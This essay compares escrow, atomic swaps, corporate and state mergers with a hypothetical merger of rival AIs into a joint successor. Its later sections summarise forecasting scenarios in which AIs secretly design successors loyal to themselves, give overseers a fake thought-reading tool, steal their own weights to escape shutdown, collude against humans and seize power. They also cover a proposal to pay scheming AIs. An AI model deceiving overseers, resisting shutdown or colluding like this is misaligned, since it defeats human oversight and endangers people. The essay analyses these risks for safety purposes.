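A break fee compensates one side if the deal fails during this gap. When Facebook (2014) agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion, it promised WhatsApp $1 billion in cash and $1 billion in shares if the deal ended because regulators withheld approval. The purchase went through, so Facebook never had to pay the fee.

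Sonova's purchase of Alpaca Audiology, a chain of American hearing clinics, shows what can happen after closing. Sonova (2022), a Swiss maker of hearing aids, announced the planned $310 million purchase on 13 January 2022. Justice Valihura (2025) described the rest of the deal in the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Thompson Street Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Sonova United States Hearing Instruments*.

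| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2022 | The two sides sign the merger agreement |
| 28 February 2022 | After the merger, $8.5 million goes into escrow: $750,000 for corrections to the price and $7.75 million for claims against the sellers |
| Autumn 2022 | The two sides settle the final price, and the agent releases the $750,000 |
| 25 August 2023 | Sonova claims the whole $7.75 million, four days before its release date |
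| 11 September 2023 | The sellers' representative sues to get the money released |
| 25 March 2024 | A lower court sides with Sonova |
| 28 April 2025 | The Delaware Supreme Court reverses that decision and sends the case back |

The sellers had promised that the clinics followed the law, but Sonova claimed that some had billed for treatment under the names of clinicians who hadn't provided it. Once the sellers of a company have their money, they can spend it or move it out of reach, so the buyer wants an escrow agent to hold part of the price until such problems have had time to surface. Sometimes the buyer keeps this part itself, which is called a holdback.

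The escrow agent in Sonova's deal could release the money on joint instructions from both sides or on a final court order. On the release date, it had to release whatever Sonova hadn't claimed. It had no duty to judge whether a claim was sound, so Sonova could freeze the full $7.75 million with a letter that gave no exact figure for its losses. The Supreme Court held that Sonova could recover money only if its letter met the contract's rules on timing and detail. But a court could excuse a failure to follow those rules if they were not an important part of the deal and the loss to Sonova would be disproportionate. More than three years after the deposit, the courts still hadn't decided who should have the money.

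Most escrows end without a claim. SRS Acquiom's *2024 M&A Claims Insights Report* (2024) covers more than 850 acquisitions whose escrows had fully paid out by mid-2024. Buyers made claims in 28 percent of them, and a claim went to judgment in 3.7 percent of those deals, or about one percent of the whole sample. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the sample leaves out disputes that were still going on, such as Sonova's.

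Sonova and the sellers put 2.5 percent of the price into escrow for 18 months to cover claims. The usual share now depends on whether the buyer has insurance against false promises by the seller. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) puts the 2025 median at 10 percent of the price without insurance and 0.5 percent with it. Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026), which covers more than 160 agreements, also finds a median of 10 percent for uninsured deals, held for 12 months. In a typical uninsured sale for $100 million, the escrow agent would hold $10 million for a year, and the sellers would receive most of the price at closing.

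Sellers can also need protection after closing. In about a quarter of recent deals, according to Fasken, the buyer owes a later payment, called an earnout, if the business does well. But the buyer runs the business after closing and can try to keep the payment from coming due. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026) describes a Delaware case in which the buyer, Krafton, dismissed key employees and seized control of operations to avoid an earnout of at least $100 million. The court reinstated the company's chief executive and gave the business 258 more days to earn the payment. In Dai's war example, the side that surrendered had no such remedy when the winner took back its compensation.

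### When software replaces the agent

Source-code escrow still uses a human agent, but the deposit is software. For example, a supplier might deposit the source code of a program that a hospital depends on. The agent releases the code to the hospital if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The agent may need to compile the code to check that the deposit is complete and up to date. The deposit protects the hospital, but the supplier keeps its own copy of the code. A handover between A and B would have to protect each of them and also ensure that neither keeps the resources it hands over.

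A smart contract replaces the escrow agent with a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. The program holds digital money and pays it out when its conditions are met. This works well if the ledger contains the evidence, such as a payment in the same currency. If the condition is that a parcel has arrived, someone has to report the arrival, and the two sides have to trust that person. One common arrangement gives a key each to the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator, and any two of the three can release the money.

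A program can also follow its instructions exactly and still do something its users never wanted. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. Most Ethereum users adopted a changed version of the ledger that returned the money, in effect overruling the contract as a court might. A and B would have nobody to overrule their successor in this way if it had a similar flaw.

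An atomic swap lets two people exchange currencies on different blockchains without an agent. Tier Nolan outlined the method on a Bitcoin forum in 2013. Suppose A has bitcoins and wants B's litecoins:

1. A picks a secret number and publishes its hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out the number.
2. A locks its bitcoins. B can take them by revealing the secret within 48 hours, and otherwise A can take them back.
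3. B locks its litecoins. A can take them by revealing the same secret within 24 hours, and otherwise B can take them back.
4. A takes the litecoins, which puts the secret on the public ledger.
5. B reads the secret and uses it to take the bitcoins.

If B never locks anything, A gets its bitcoins back after 48 hours. If A never reveals the secret, both get their own coins back. The deadlines have to differ, because with a single deadline A could reveal the secret at the last second and leave B no time to use it. A still has a small advantage, since it can watch prices for most of a day and let the swap lapse if litecoins fall.

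In the swap, the two ledgers act as the trusted third party that fair exchange has been proved to need. They have to keep running, keep time and accept both sides' transactions. If A controlled most of the computing power behind the Bitcoin ledger, it could take the litecoins, block B's claim to the bitcoins until the 48 hours had passed, and then take the bitcoins back as well. People can usually rely on the ledgers because thousands of strangers run the computers behind them, but two AIs that dominated the world might control most of those computers. The method also works only for assets that exist as entries on a ledger, so it couldn't transfer a factory, which has to change hands physically.

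### Why people can trust the agent

An escrow agent holding $7.75 million could gain a lot by stealing it, so its honesty depends on what it would lose by doing so. In California, an escrow company needs a licence and a yearly independent audit. It must keep deposits in a separate trust account that creditors can't seize. It must also post a bond of at least $25,000, and staff with access to the money need their own bonds.

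A bond of that size is far smaller than many deposits, so most of the protection has to come from the courts and the escrow company's interest in future business. Suppose a company expects $20 million in future profits if it stays honest and would lose them all if it stole. It would lose money by stealing $7.75 million, even if no court punished it. If it held $100 million, it would net $80 million by stealing, and only the threat of punishment would deter it.

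For A and B, the deposit would be everything they own. An escrow agent that stole it would not need future customers, since it would already hold whatever they could have paid with. No court could punish it either. A and B would have to rely on the agent not wanting the assets, so they would still need to check its goals.

Money also keeps most of its value while in an account, but an army in storage can't defend its owner. Whoever held A's army would have to keep most of it ready to fight, and would need much more judgment than an escrow agent does.

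### Holding payments to AIs in escrow

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes using escrow for deals between people and AIs. A schemer is an AI that secretly works towards goals its developers don't want, and an early schemer has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI expects more capable models to replace it soon, so it may prefer a modest payment to a takeover attempt that would almost certainly fail.

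Under the proposal, the developer gives a foundation money earmarked for that AI's interests. In return, the AI reveals how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research and reports known security flaws. The foundation invests most of the money and holds it until the world is stable and there are better tools for reading an AI's motives. People then use stored records to judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal. If it did, it can spend the money on anything harmless, such as computing time or a favourite cause.

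AIs are not legal persons and can't sue for payment, so the foundation's trustees would make contracts on the AI's behalf. The AI would then mainly have to trust the trustees instead of the developer. Redwood admits that binding trustees to serve a misaligned AI might be hard, because the legal system isn't set up for it, and recommends choosing trustees who care about the task.

The long wait makes the scheme unattractive to an impatient AI. If an AI counted each year of delay as a loss of 10 percent, it would value a payment 20 years away about an eighth as much as the same payment today. The AI also takes a risk by negotiating, since it can't take back what it has revealed, and by default it won't remember the conversation. Redwood suggests that the developer promise to compensate the AI for this risk.

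Redwood's scheme has a better chance of working than an escrow between A and B because people still hold most of the power, courts can partly supervise the trustees, and the payment is a tiny part of what its holders own. Redwood notes that a powerful AI that always wants more resources might ignore the offer and try to take over. It also suggests that a future superintelligence could settle the exact terms through idealised bargaining. The parties would then trust a later agent to carry out their deal, much as A and B would trust a successor.

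### Comparing escrow with a joint successor

| | Escrow in a company sale | Atomic swap | Joint successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the assets | An independent agent | Two public ledgers | The successor |
| How much they hold | Often 10% of the price or less | The coins in the swap | Everything both parties own |
| Who judges the conditions | Both sides together, or a court | Code that checks the secret and the time | The successor |
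| Whether assets can go back | Yes, if the deal or a claim fails | Yes, after the deadline | Only while a party is still running to receive them |
| What happens on breach | A court can award the money | Both sides recover their coins, if they act in time | The successor acts for the party that transferred. If the successor itself breaks the deal, nobody can stop it |
| How long it lasts | About a year | Hours or days | As long as the successor runs |

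The most obvious difference between an escrow agent and a successor is that the agent hands over the assets it holds, while the successor keeps and uses them. The agent gives the money to the seller if the sale goes through and returns it to the buyer if the deal fails. Either way, the agent keeps only its fee, so the two sides need it to behave well only for a limited time.

A successor could also return assets during part of the handover. In Dai's version, it acts for A if only A has transferred its resources. A could also delay shutting down until B had transferred too, so that the successor could return A's factories if B backed out. Until B transferred, the successor would work much like an escrow agent, except that it would also have to keep A's defences running. It could not return anything after both parties had shut down, because neither would be left to receive it.

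Suppose A and B kept running for a year after the handover and could recall their resources only by joint instruction, as in the Sonova escrow. Neither could then back out alone, which solves part of the commitment problem. But suppose they find a flaw that leaves A worse off by 10 and B better off by 6. B will sign the recall only if A offers it more than 6, so correcting the flaw requires another bargain. If B instead gained 12 from the flaw, A would not be willing to offer enough to persuade B to sign.

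A holdback would be easier to copy. The successor could first give each party's goals 45 percent of the weight and keep the last 10 percent in reserve while it searched for hidden armies and data centres. It would divide the reserve equally if it found none, or give it all to A if it found that B had cheated. B would then get 45 percent instead of 50, so the holdback would deter B only from hiding something worth less than those 5 points. The successor would also have to judge the evidence alone, and A might have planted some of it.

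### Dow and DuPont's new parent company

Companies sometimes merge by creating a new parent company. The chemical companies Dow and DuPont agreed to do this in December 2015. DowDuPont's *Final Proxy Statement/Prospectus* (2016), which asked shareholders to vote for the plan, explains that each company would merge with a subsidiary of a new corporation, DowDuPont. The mergers made DowDuPont the owner of both companies.

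The merger of Dow and DuPont closed on 31 August 2017. DowDuPont (2017) announced that Dow's shareholders had received one share in the new company for each Dow share, and DuPont's shareholders had received 1.282 for each DuPont share, which gave each group about half of the company. The board had eight directors from each side. Dow's former chief executive became executive chairman, and DuPont's became chief executive.

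The two sides had also agreed to split DowDuPont into three companies, for agriculture, materials and specialty products, and expected this to take 18 months. Less than two weeks after the merger, the board moved businesses with about $8 billion in yearly sales from the planned materials company to the specialty one, after some large shareholders pressed for changes. According to DowDuPont (2019), the materials company, again named Dow, separated from DowDuPont on 1 April 2019, a month later than planned. The other two separated from each other on 1 June.

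DowDuPont therefore kept the main promise, although its new board changed what each company would contain. The directors owed legal duties to the shareholders, who could sue them or vote them out. The old companies also carried on as subsidiaries with their own staff and factories, which made it easier to divide the business again.

The merger of Dow and DuPont gives only limited support for a joint successor. The people who owned the two companies before the merger owned DowDuPont afterwards, so those whom a broken promise would hurt could still enforce it. The rival AIs, A and B, would leave behind no shareholders to enforce their agreement, and no court would hear a complaint.

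### The union of England and Scotland

States have no court above them when they merge. In 1706 negotiators for England and Scotland agreed on a 25-article treaty that replaced the two countries' parliaments with a single Parliament of Great Britain on 1 May 1707. The sitting English members kept their seats without an election, and the outgoing Scottish Parliament chose the first Scottish members from among its own members.

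Scotland received 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, about 8 percent. It had roughly a sixth of the population, but under the treaty it would pay only £48,000 in land tax for every £2 million or so that England paid. The Scottish members could never outvote the English ones, so Scotland relied on promises written into the treaty and the acts that ratified it.

| What Scotland was to keep | What became of it |
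|---|---|
| Its highest civil court, the Court of Session, "in all time coming" | The court still sits |
| Presbyterian church government | It survives, but in 1712 Parliament restored the right of landowners and other patrons to choose ministers, and didn't repeal this until 1874 |
| Freedom from the malt tax during the current war | Parliament extended the tax to Scotland in 1713, before Britain had made peace with Spain |
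| Hereditary courts, as the property of their owners | Parliament abolished most of them in 1747 and compensated the owners |

Scottish politicians were so angry about the malt tax that they proposed dissolving the union. The House of Lords rejected the motion by only four votes. Patronage caused a longer quarrel, and in 1843 about a third of the ministers left the Church of Scotland to found a new church.

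The courts gave Scotland little help. *MacCormick v Lord Advocate* was a 1953 case about the Queen's title. In it, Lord Cooper, Scotland's most senior judge, doubted that the new Parliament had inherited the unlimited power that English lawyers claimed for the old one. But he doubted too that any court could rule on whether Parliament had broken the treaty in a matter of public law.

The Court of Session and the Presbyterian church probably lasted because lawyers, ministers and churchgoers kept defending them. After a full merger, nobody would be left to defend A's goals. But A and B would try to give the successor goals that made it keep their promises without anyone pressing it, which nobody could do with a Parliament whose members change at every election. If they failed, A would be in a worse position than Scotland, because the Scots could still protest, vote and rebel.

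Scotland regained its own parliament in 1999, under an act of the British Parliament. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament couldn't hold a referendum on independence without the British Parliament's permission, so Scotland's legal route out of the union still depends on the parliament that the union created.

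## Two published scenarios in which rival AIs build a successor

Mergers between companies and between states are documented, but mergers between AIs exist only in fiction. Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project follow rival AIs from their first contact to a working joint creation, which both stories call Consensus-1. The first, *AI 2027*, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but the forecasters still compare guessing the strategy of such AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Consensus-1 works in both stories because the writers decided it would, so the stories aren't evidence that real AIs could build a working successor. They are more useful for showing which steps are easy to imagine and which the writers skipped.

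### The sham treaty in *AI 2027*

In the story's "race" ending, an American AI called Agent-4 has goals its developers didn't intend. It secretly designs its replacement, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of following the company's written specification. Agent-4 hasn't worked out its long-term goals, so it gives Agent-5 the simpler goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The leading Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, also has unintended goals. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other's interests against people.

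Each AI then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. In 2029, after a huge arms build-up, the two governments agree to end it. The AIs propose the treaty's central term, that both of them be replaced by a successor that wants both countries to flourish. They jointly design this successor, called Consensus-1, and its hardware. America replaces Agent-5's chips under international monitoring, and China follows a similar procedure.

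The public treaty is a sham that hides a real bargain between the AIs. Consensus-1's goals combine those of its two makers, and it doesn't care about people. It behaves well until it is sure of winning, so confidence in it grows every week. In mid-2030 it wipes out humanity with biological weapons and drones.

According to the footnotes to *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 serves Agent-5 and the Chinese AI, and Agent-5 serves Agent-4. Agent-4's own goals are a complicated mix of drives to do impressive research, gain knowledge and resources, and protect the collective of its copies. One footnote compares Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, who can shape all later generations as they please. *AI 2027* adds in another footnote that the Chinese side's goals may be somewhat different, but gives no details because "it didn't seem important".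 It never explains how much weight each side's goals received or how the two sides agreed on that weighting.

Agent-4's instructions to Agent-5 suggest how an AI without a clear utility function could take part in a merger. Such an AI could ask the successor to protect it while it works out what it wants. But the AI would have to keep running, so this would not be a full merger. The story leaves open whether any copies of Agent-4 survive the replacement of the chips.

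The AIs would have some help in checking Consensus-1. Agent-4 learned to interpret its own neural network, and much of Agent-5 consists of readable, though very long and arcane, code. But Agent-5 seems far more capable than its rival, DeepCent-2, which is only mildly superhuman in early 2028. Agent-5 has already given its human overseers a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 could try a similar trick on DeepCent-2, and the story doesn't explain how DeepCent-2 would detect it.

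The international monitors can't help with this because they can see that new chips have replaced old ones, but not what Consensus-1 wants. This suits both AIs, which need to see the replacement happen while hiding their bargain from people.

In the story, gradual replacement guards against defection, because a side that cheats will have its own converted chips turned against it. The story doesn't address hold-up, since it skips from the agreement to the replacement ceremony. The cost of the chips might matter little to countries whose factories make a million robots a month. Designing hardware together is riskier, since each AI might have to reveal what it knows about chips while the other is heavily armed.

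### Merging by mixing copies

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario contains two attempts at a merger. In the first, Agent-4 expects its American developers to shut it down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal its weights. Deep-1, the AI that already runs most of the work at the Chinese company DeepCent, starts a few copies of Agent-4, evades the company's monitoring and talks to them. The two AIs then form their "corporate merger" by spreading copies of both throughout DeepCent's research.

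In this kind of merger, the AIs rely on mutual dependence to prevent defection, since without the other, each would probably end up powerless compared with the United States. They don't need to build a new agent, combine their utility functions or hand over their resources.

Agent-4 contributes mainly knowledge, which it can't take back. With its help, Deep-1 becomes nearly as capable as Agent-4, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2. Later the same month, DeepCent's human managers freeze every copy of Agent-4, partly because they fear sabotage and partly because they no longer need it. This resembles hold-up because Agent-4 has already made an investment it can't recover, though the managers, not Deep-2, take advantage of that. Agent-4 survives because it has already sent copies of itself to computers elsewhere.

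Deep-2 remains loyal because, according to the forecasters, it still can't take over alone. When the two later divide their gains, Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government. Agent-4 therefore helped strengthen its partner's bargaining position.

### An enforcer for a three-way split

By December 2027, more than a dozen governments are using Agent-4. Together, Agent-4 and Deep-2 control many weapons, and Agent-4 has helped terrorist groups start making dangerous viruses. Even so, in November the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. They also expect to fall behind Elara-3, an American AI whose goals are close to those its developers intended. They offer a deal in which Elara-3 would keep Earth and get 25 percent of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 would get another 25 percent, and Deep-2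 would get 50 percent.

Elara-3 accepts, although its side would probably win a war. Suppose a war would give it a 90 percent chance of keeping everything and otherwise leave it with nothing. Leaving aside the damage from the war, it should accept the deal only if Earth and a quarter of space are worth at least 90 percent as much to it as Earth and all of space. That might be true for an AI serving people who care mostly about Earth. Elara-3 also dreads the deaths a war would cause and dislikes risk as much as the people it represents do. Its rivals expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, so they are more willing to gamble, which makes their threats more believable.

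Consensus-1 must run on most of the world's AI chips to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and the secret division of space, and these must be new chips that can run nothing else. The three AIs survive with their separate goals but give up most of the world's AI computing power, so the arrangement has much in common with a handover.

The AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough of the new chips. Until then, they have to maintain the deal by other means.

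| Period in the story | How the sides enforce the deal |
|---|---|
| Early 2028 | They shut down about 90 percent of AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. |
| Spring 2028 | Tamper-resistant devices let auditors confirm that servers aren't training AI. The first new chips arrive, and Consensus-1 starts running. |
| End of 2028 | Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI progress. |

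The early measures are crude but easy to verify, because an inspector can see that a data centre is off or that a cable has been cut. They badly disrupt the economy and require stifling surveillance. AI companies can still serve the public, within strict limits, because only 13 percent of AI computing power was used for this before the shutdown. The forecasters say such measures work in the story only because people had already invested in the technology.

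Hidden data centres are the main weakness of the early measures. Intelligence agencies hope that these centres hold less than 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. But the legal data centres can't train new models once their cables have been cut, so a hidden cluster with even a few percent of the world's chips could be the only place where anyone can train a better AI.

The waiting period could also shift the balance of power. Computing power is America's main advantage, and the shutdown stops Elara-3 from using it to pull ahead. Its rivals promise not to make more biological weapons, which is harder to verify than a shutdown, and they remain ready to attempt a takeover if the deal fails. They could then demand more than the 75 percent they were promised. The forecasters say the deal could collapse at any time, but nobody in the story tries to renegotiate it.

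An earlier episode shows why the AIs are still "not entirely confident" at the end that Consensus-1's goals include their deal. The US Department of Energy had Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other for a week, using hundreds of tests, tools for looking inside their networks, and each other's memories. Elara-3 became increasingly sure, correctly, that Agent-4 was working against its developers. But Agent-4 had removed the most damaging evidence from its records and drew attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour, so the human scientists found the results ambiguous.

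Elara-3 faces a harder task with Consensus-1 because its two co-designers are allies who could hide something from it. The story reports that the design succeeded but doesn't explain how Elara-3 protects itself. The scenario's main writer thinks the deal could just as plausibly fail and lead to world war, and chose the successful version largely because it was easier to model.

Both scenarios end with a Consensus-1, but this is weak evidence that real AIs would build one. The writer of the second took the idea from the first after running into problems with other endings, and doesn't know whether this reflects "a lack of imagination" or something real. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, finds the second story a little too fast and optimistic, but says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. Those exercises may show that people find such a treaty attractive,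 but they can't test whether AIs could verify each other's work.

### What happens to the people in charge

So far A and B have acted only for themselves, but a real AI would probably have owners or overseers who could object to a merger. In both scenarios, people have to approve the deal, and the AIs persuade them by offering an end to a frightening arms race.

In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and the White House accepts the deal as the only way forward. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about the arms-control treaty but not about the division of space. In later decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which realise too late that their AIs have betrayed them. Consensus-1 keeps the AIs' agreement, but those governments had never been told what it was. A successor can therefore be completely honest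 with the AIs that built it while betraying the people those AIs were supposed to serve.

A commenter on Dai's 2019 post compared rival AIs to the European colonial powers. Those powers often fought one another but still divided much of Africa and Asia between them, and they often left their local allies out of the deals. The commenter expected competing AIs to find a similar way to exclude people.

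Owners have some power while they control the hardware. DeepCent's managers unknowingly broke up the merger of Deep-1 and Agent-4 within weeks by switching off one side. They couldn't have done this after a full handover.

### Whether a correctable AI can merge

Owners might try to keep control by building a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets them shut down or change both it and any successor it creates. Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that corrigibility could put an AI at a disadvantage.

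Suppose A's owner can correct A, but nobody can correct B. If their successor obeys A's owner, B hands everything it owns to a machine that A's owner can redirect. If the successor obeys nobody, A's owner loses control of everything A had. Either way, one side has a reason to refuse. B can still merge with other AIs like itself and avoid the losses from conflict, while A can't. The same difficulty arises if two AIs accept correction from different people. Dai concluded that any safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs.

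But B might sometimes accept the risk. In the earlier war example, B expects 0.4 of the total property from fighting and 0.5 from an even split. If A's owner has a probability *c* of using the power of correction to take everything, the split is worth 0.5 × (1 − *c*) to B, so B should accept if *c* is below 20 percent. If A offers B 60 percent of the property, the limit rises to about 33 percent. A correctable AI might therefore still merge, but the less other AIs trusted its owner, the better the terms it would have to offer.

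If people can correct both AIs, the two owners could each hold a key to the successor, with both keys required to change it. People would remain in charge, but either owner could block a repair, just as either party could block a joint recall of resources.

In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 answers to the White House, yet it makes a deal with two AIs that resist any change to their goals. The deal is possible because Elara-3's overseers agree to an enforcer that, as far as the story tells, they can't overrule. Elara-3 survives the deal, so they can still correct it. An enforcer may therefore suit a correctable AI better than a full merger would.

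Another commenter questioned whether cooperation is a competitive advantage. In evolution, an organism can often do better by benefiting from others' cooperation without cooperating itself. Dai replied that the argument was about cooperation with a mechanism that makes it mutual, such as a merger. This answers the objection only if the AIs can verify the successor well enough to prevent cheating.

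Other critics doubt that AIs will suddenly become able to merge. In an online debate, one argued that the ability to coordinate will grow gradually and that people will probably hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better at it than humans. Power would become concentrated step by step, so people could notice the harm and pull back. Meanwhile, AIs with different goals would still do better by trading and obeying laws than by fighting. Someone replied that gradual progress doesn't stop sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as a single agent.

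The ability to merge could plausibly develop gradually, as the gradual view holds. This weakens Dai's argument for the near future, since a correctable AI is at no disadvantage if its rivals can't merge either. But gradual progress helps people only if it is slow enough and they can see it. In the 2026 scenario, the treaty is signed less than three months after Agent-4 and Deep-1 first talk, and the AIs hide most of what they do.

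*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* points out that AIs would need much better ways of interpreting one another before they could coordinate by reading each other's code. The same methods could help people check their own AIs before any merger. In *AI 2027*, however, Agent-4 makes the breakthrough in these methods first and hides it from its overseers by pretending its research is too complicated to explain.

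The forecasters have since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments make the deal themselves, long before AIs are powerful enough to make one for them. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement in AI. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on alignment, and people can still reverse course along the way. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls this a "verified slowdown" and would let several companies in different countries advance slowly, so no single successor would take over from them all.
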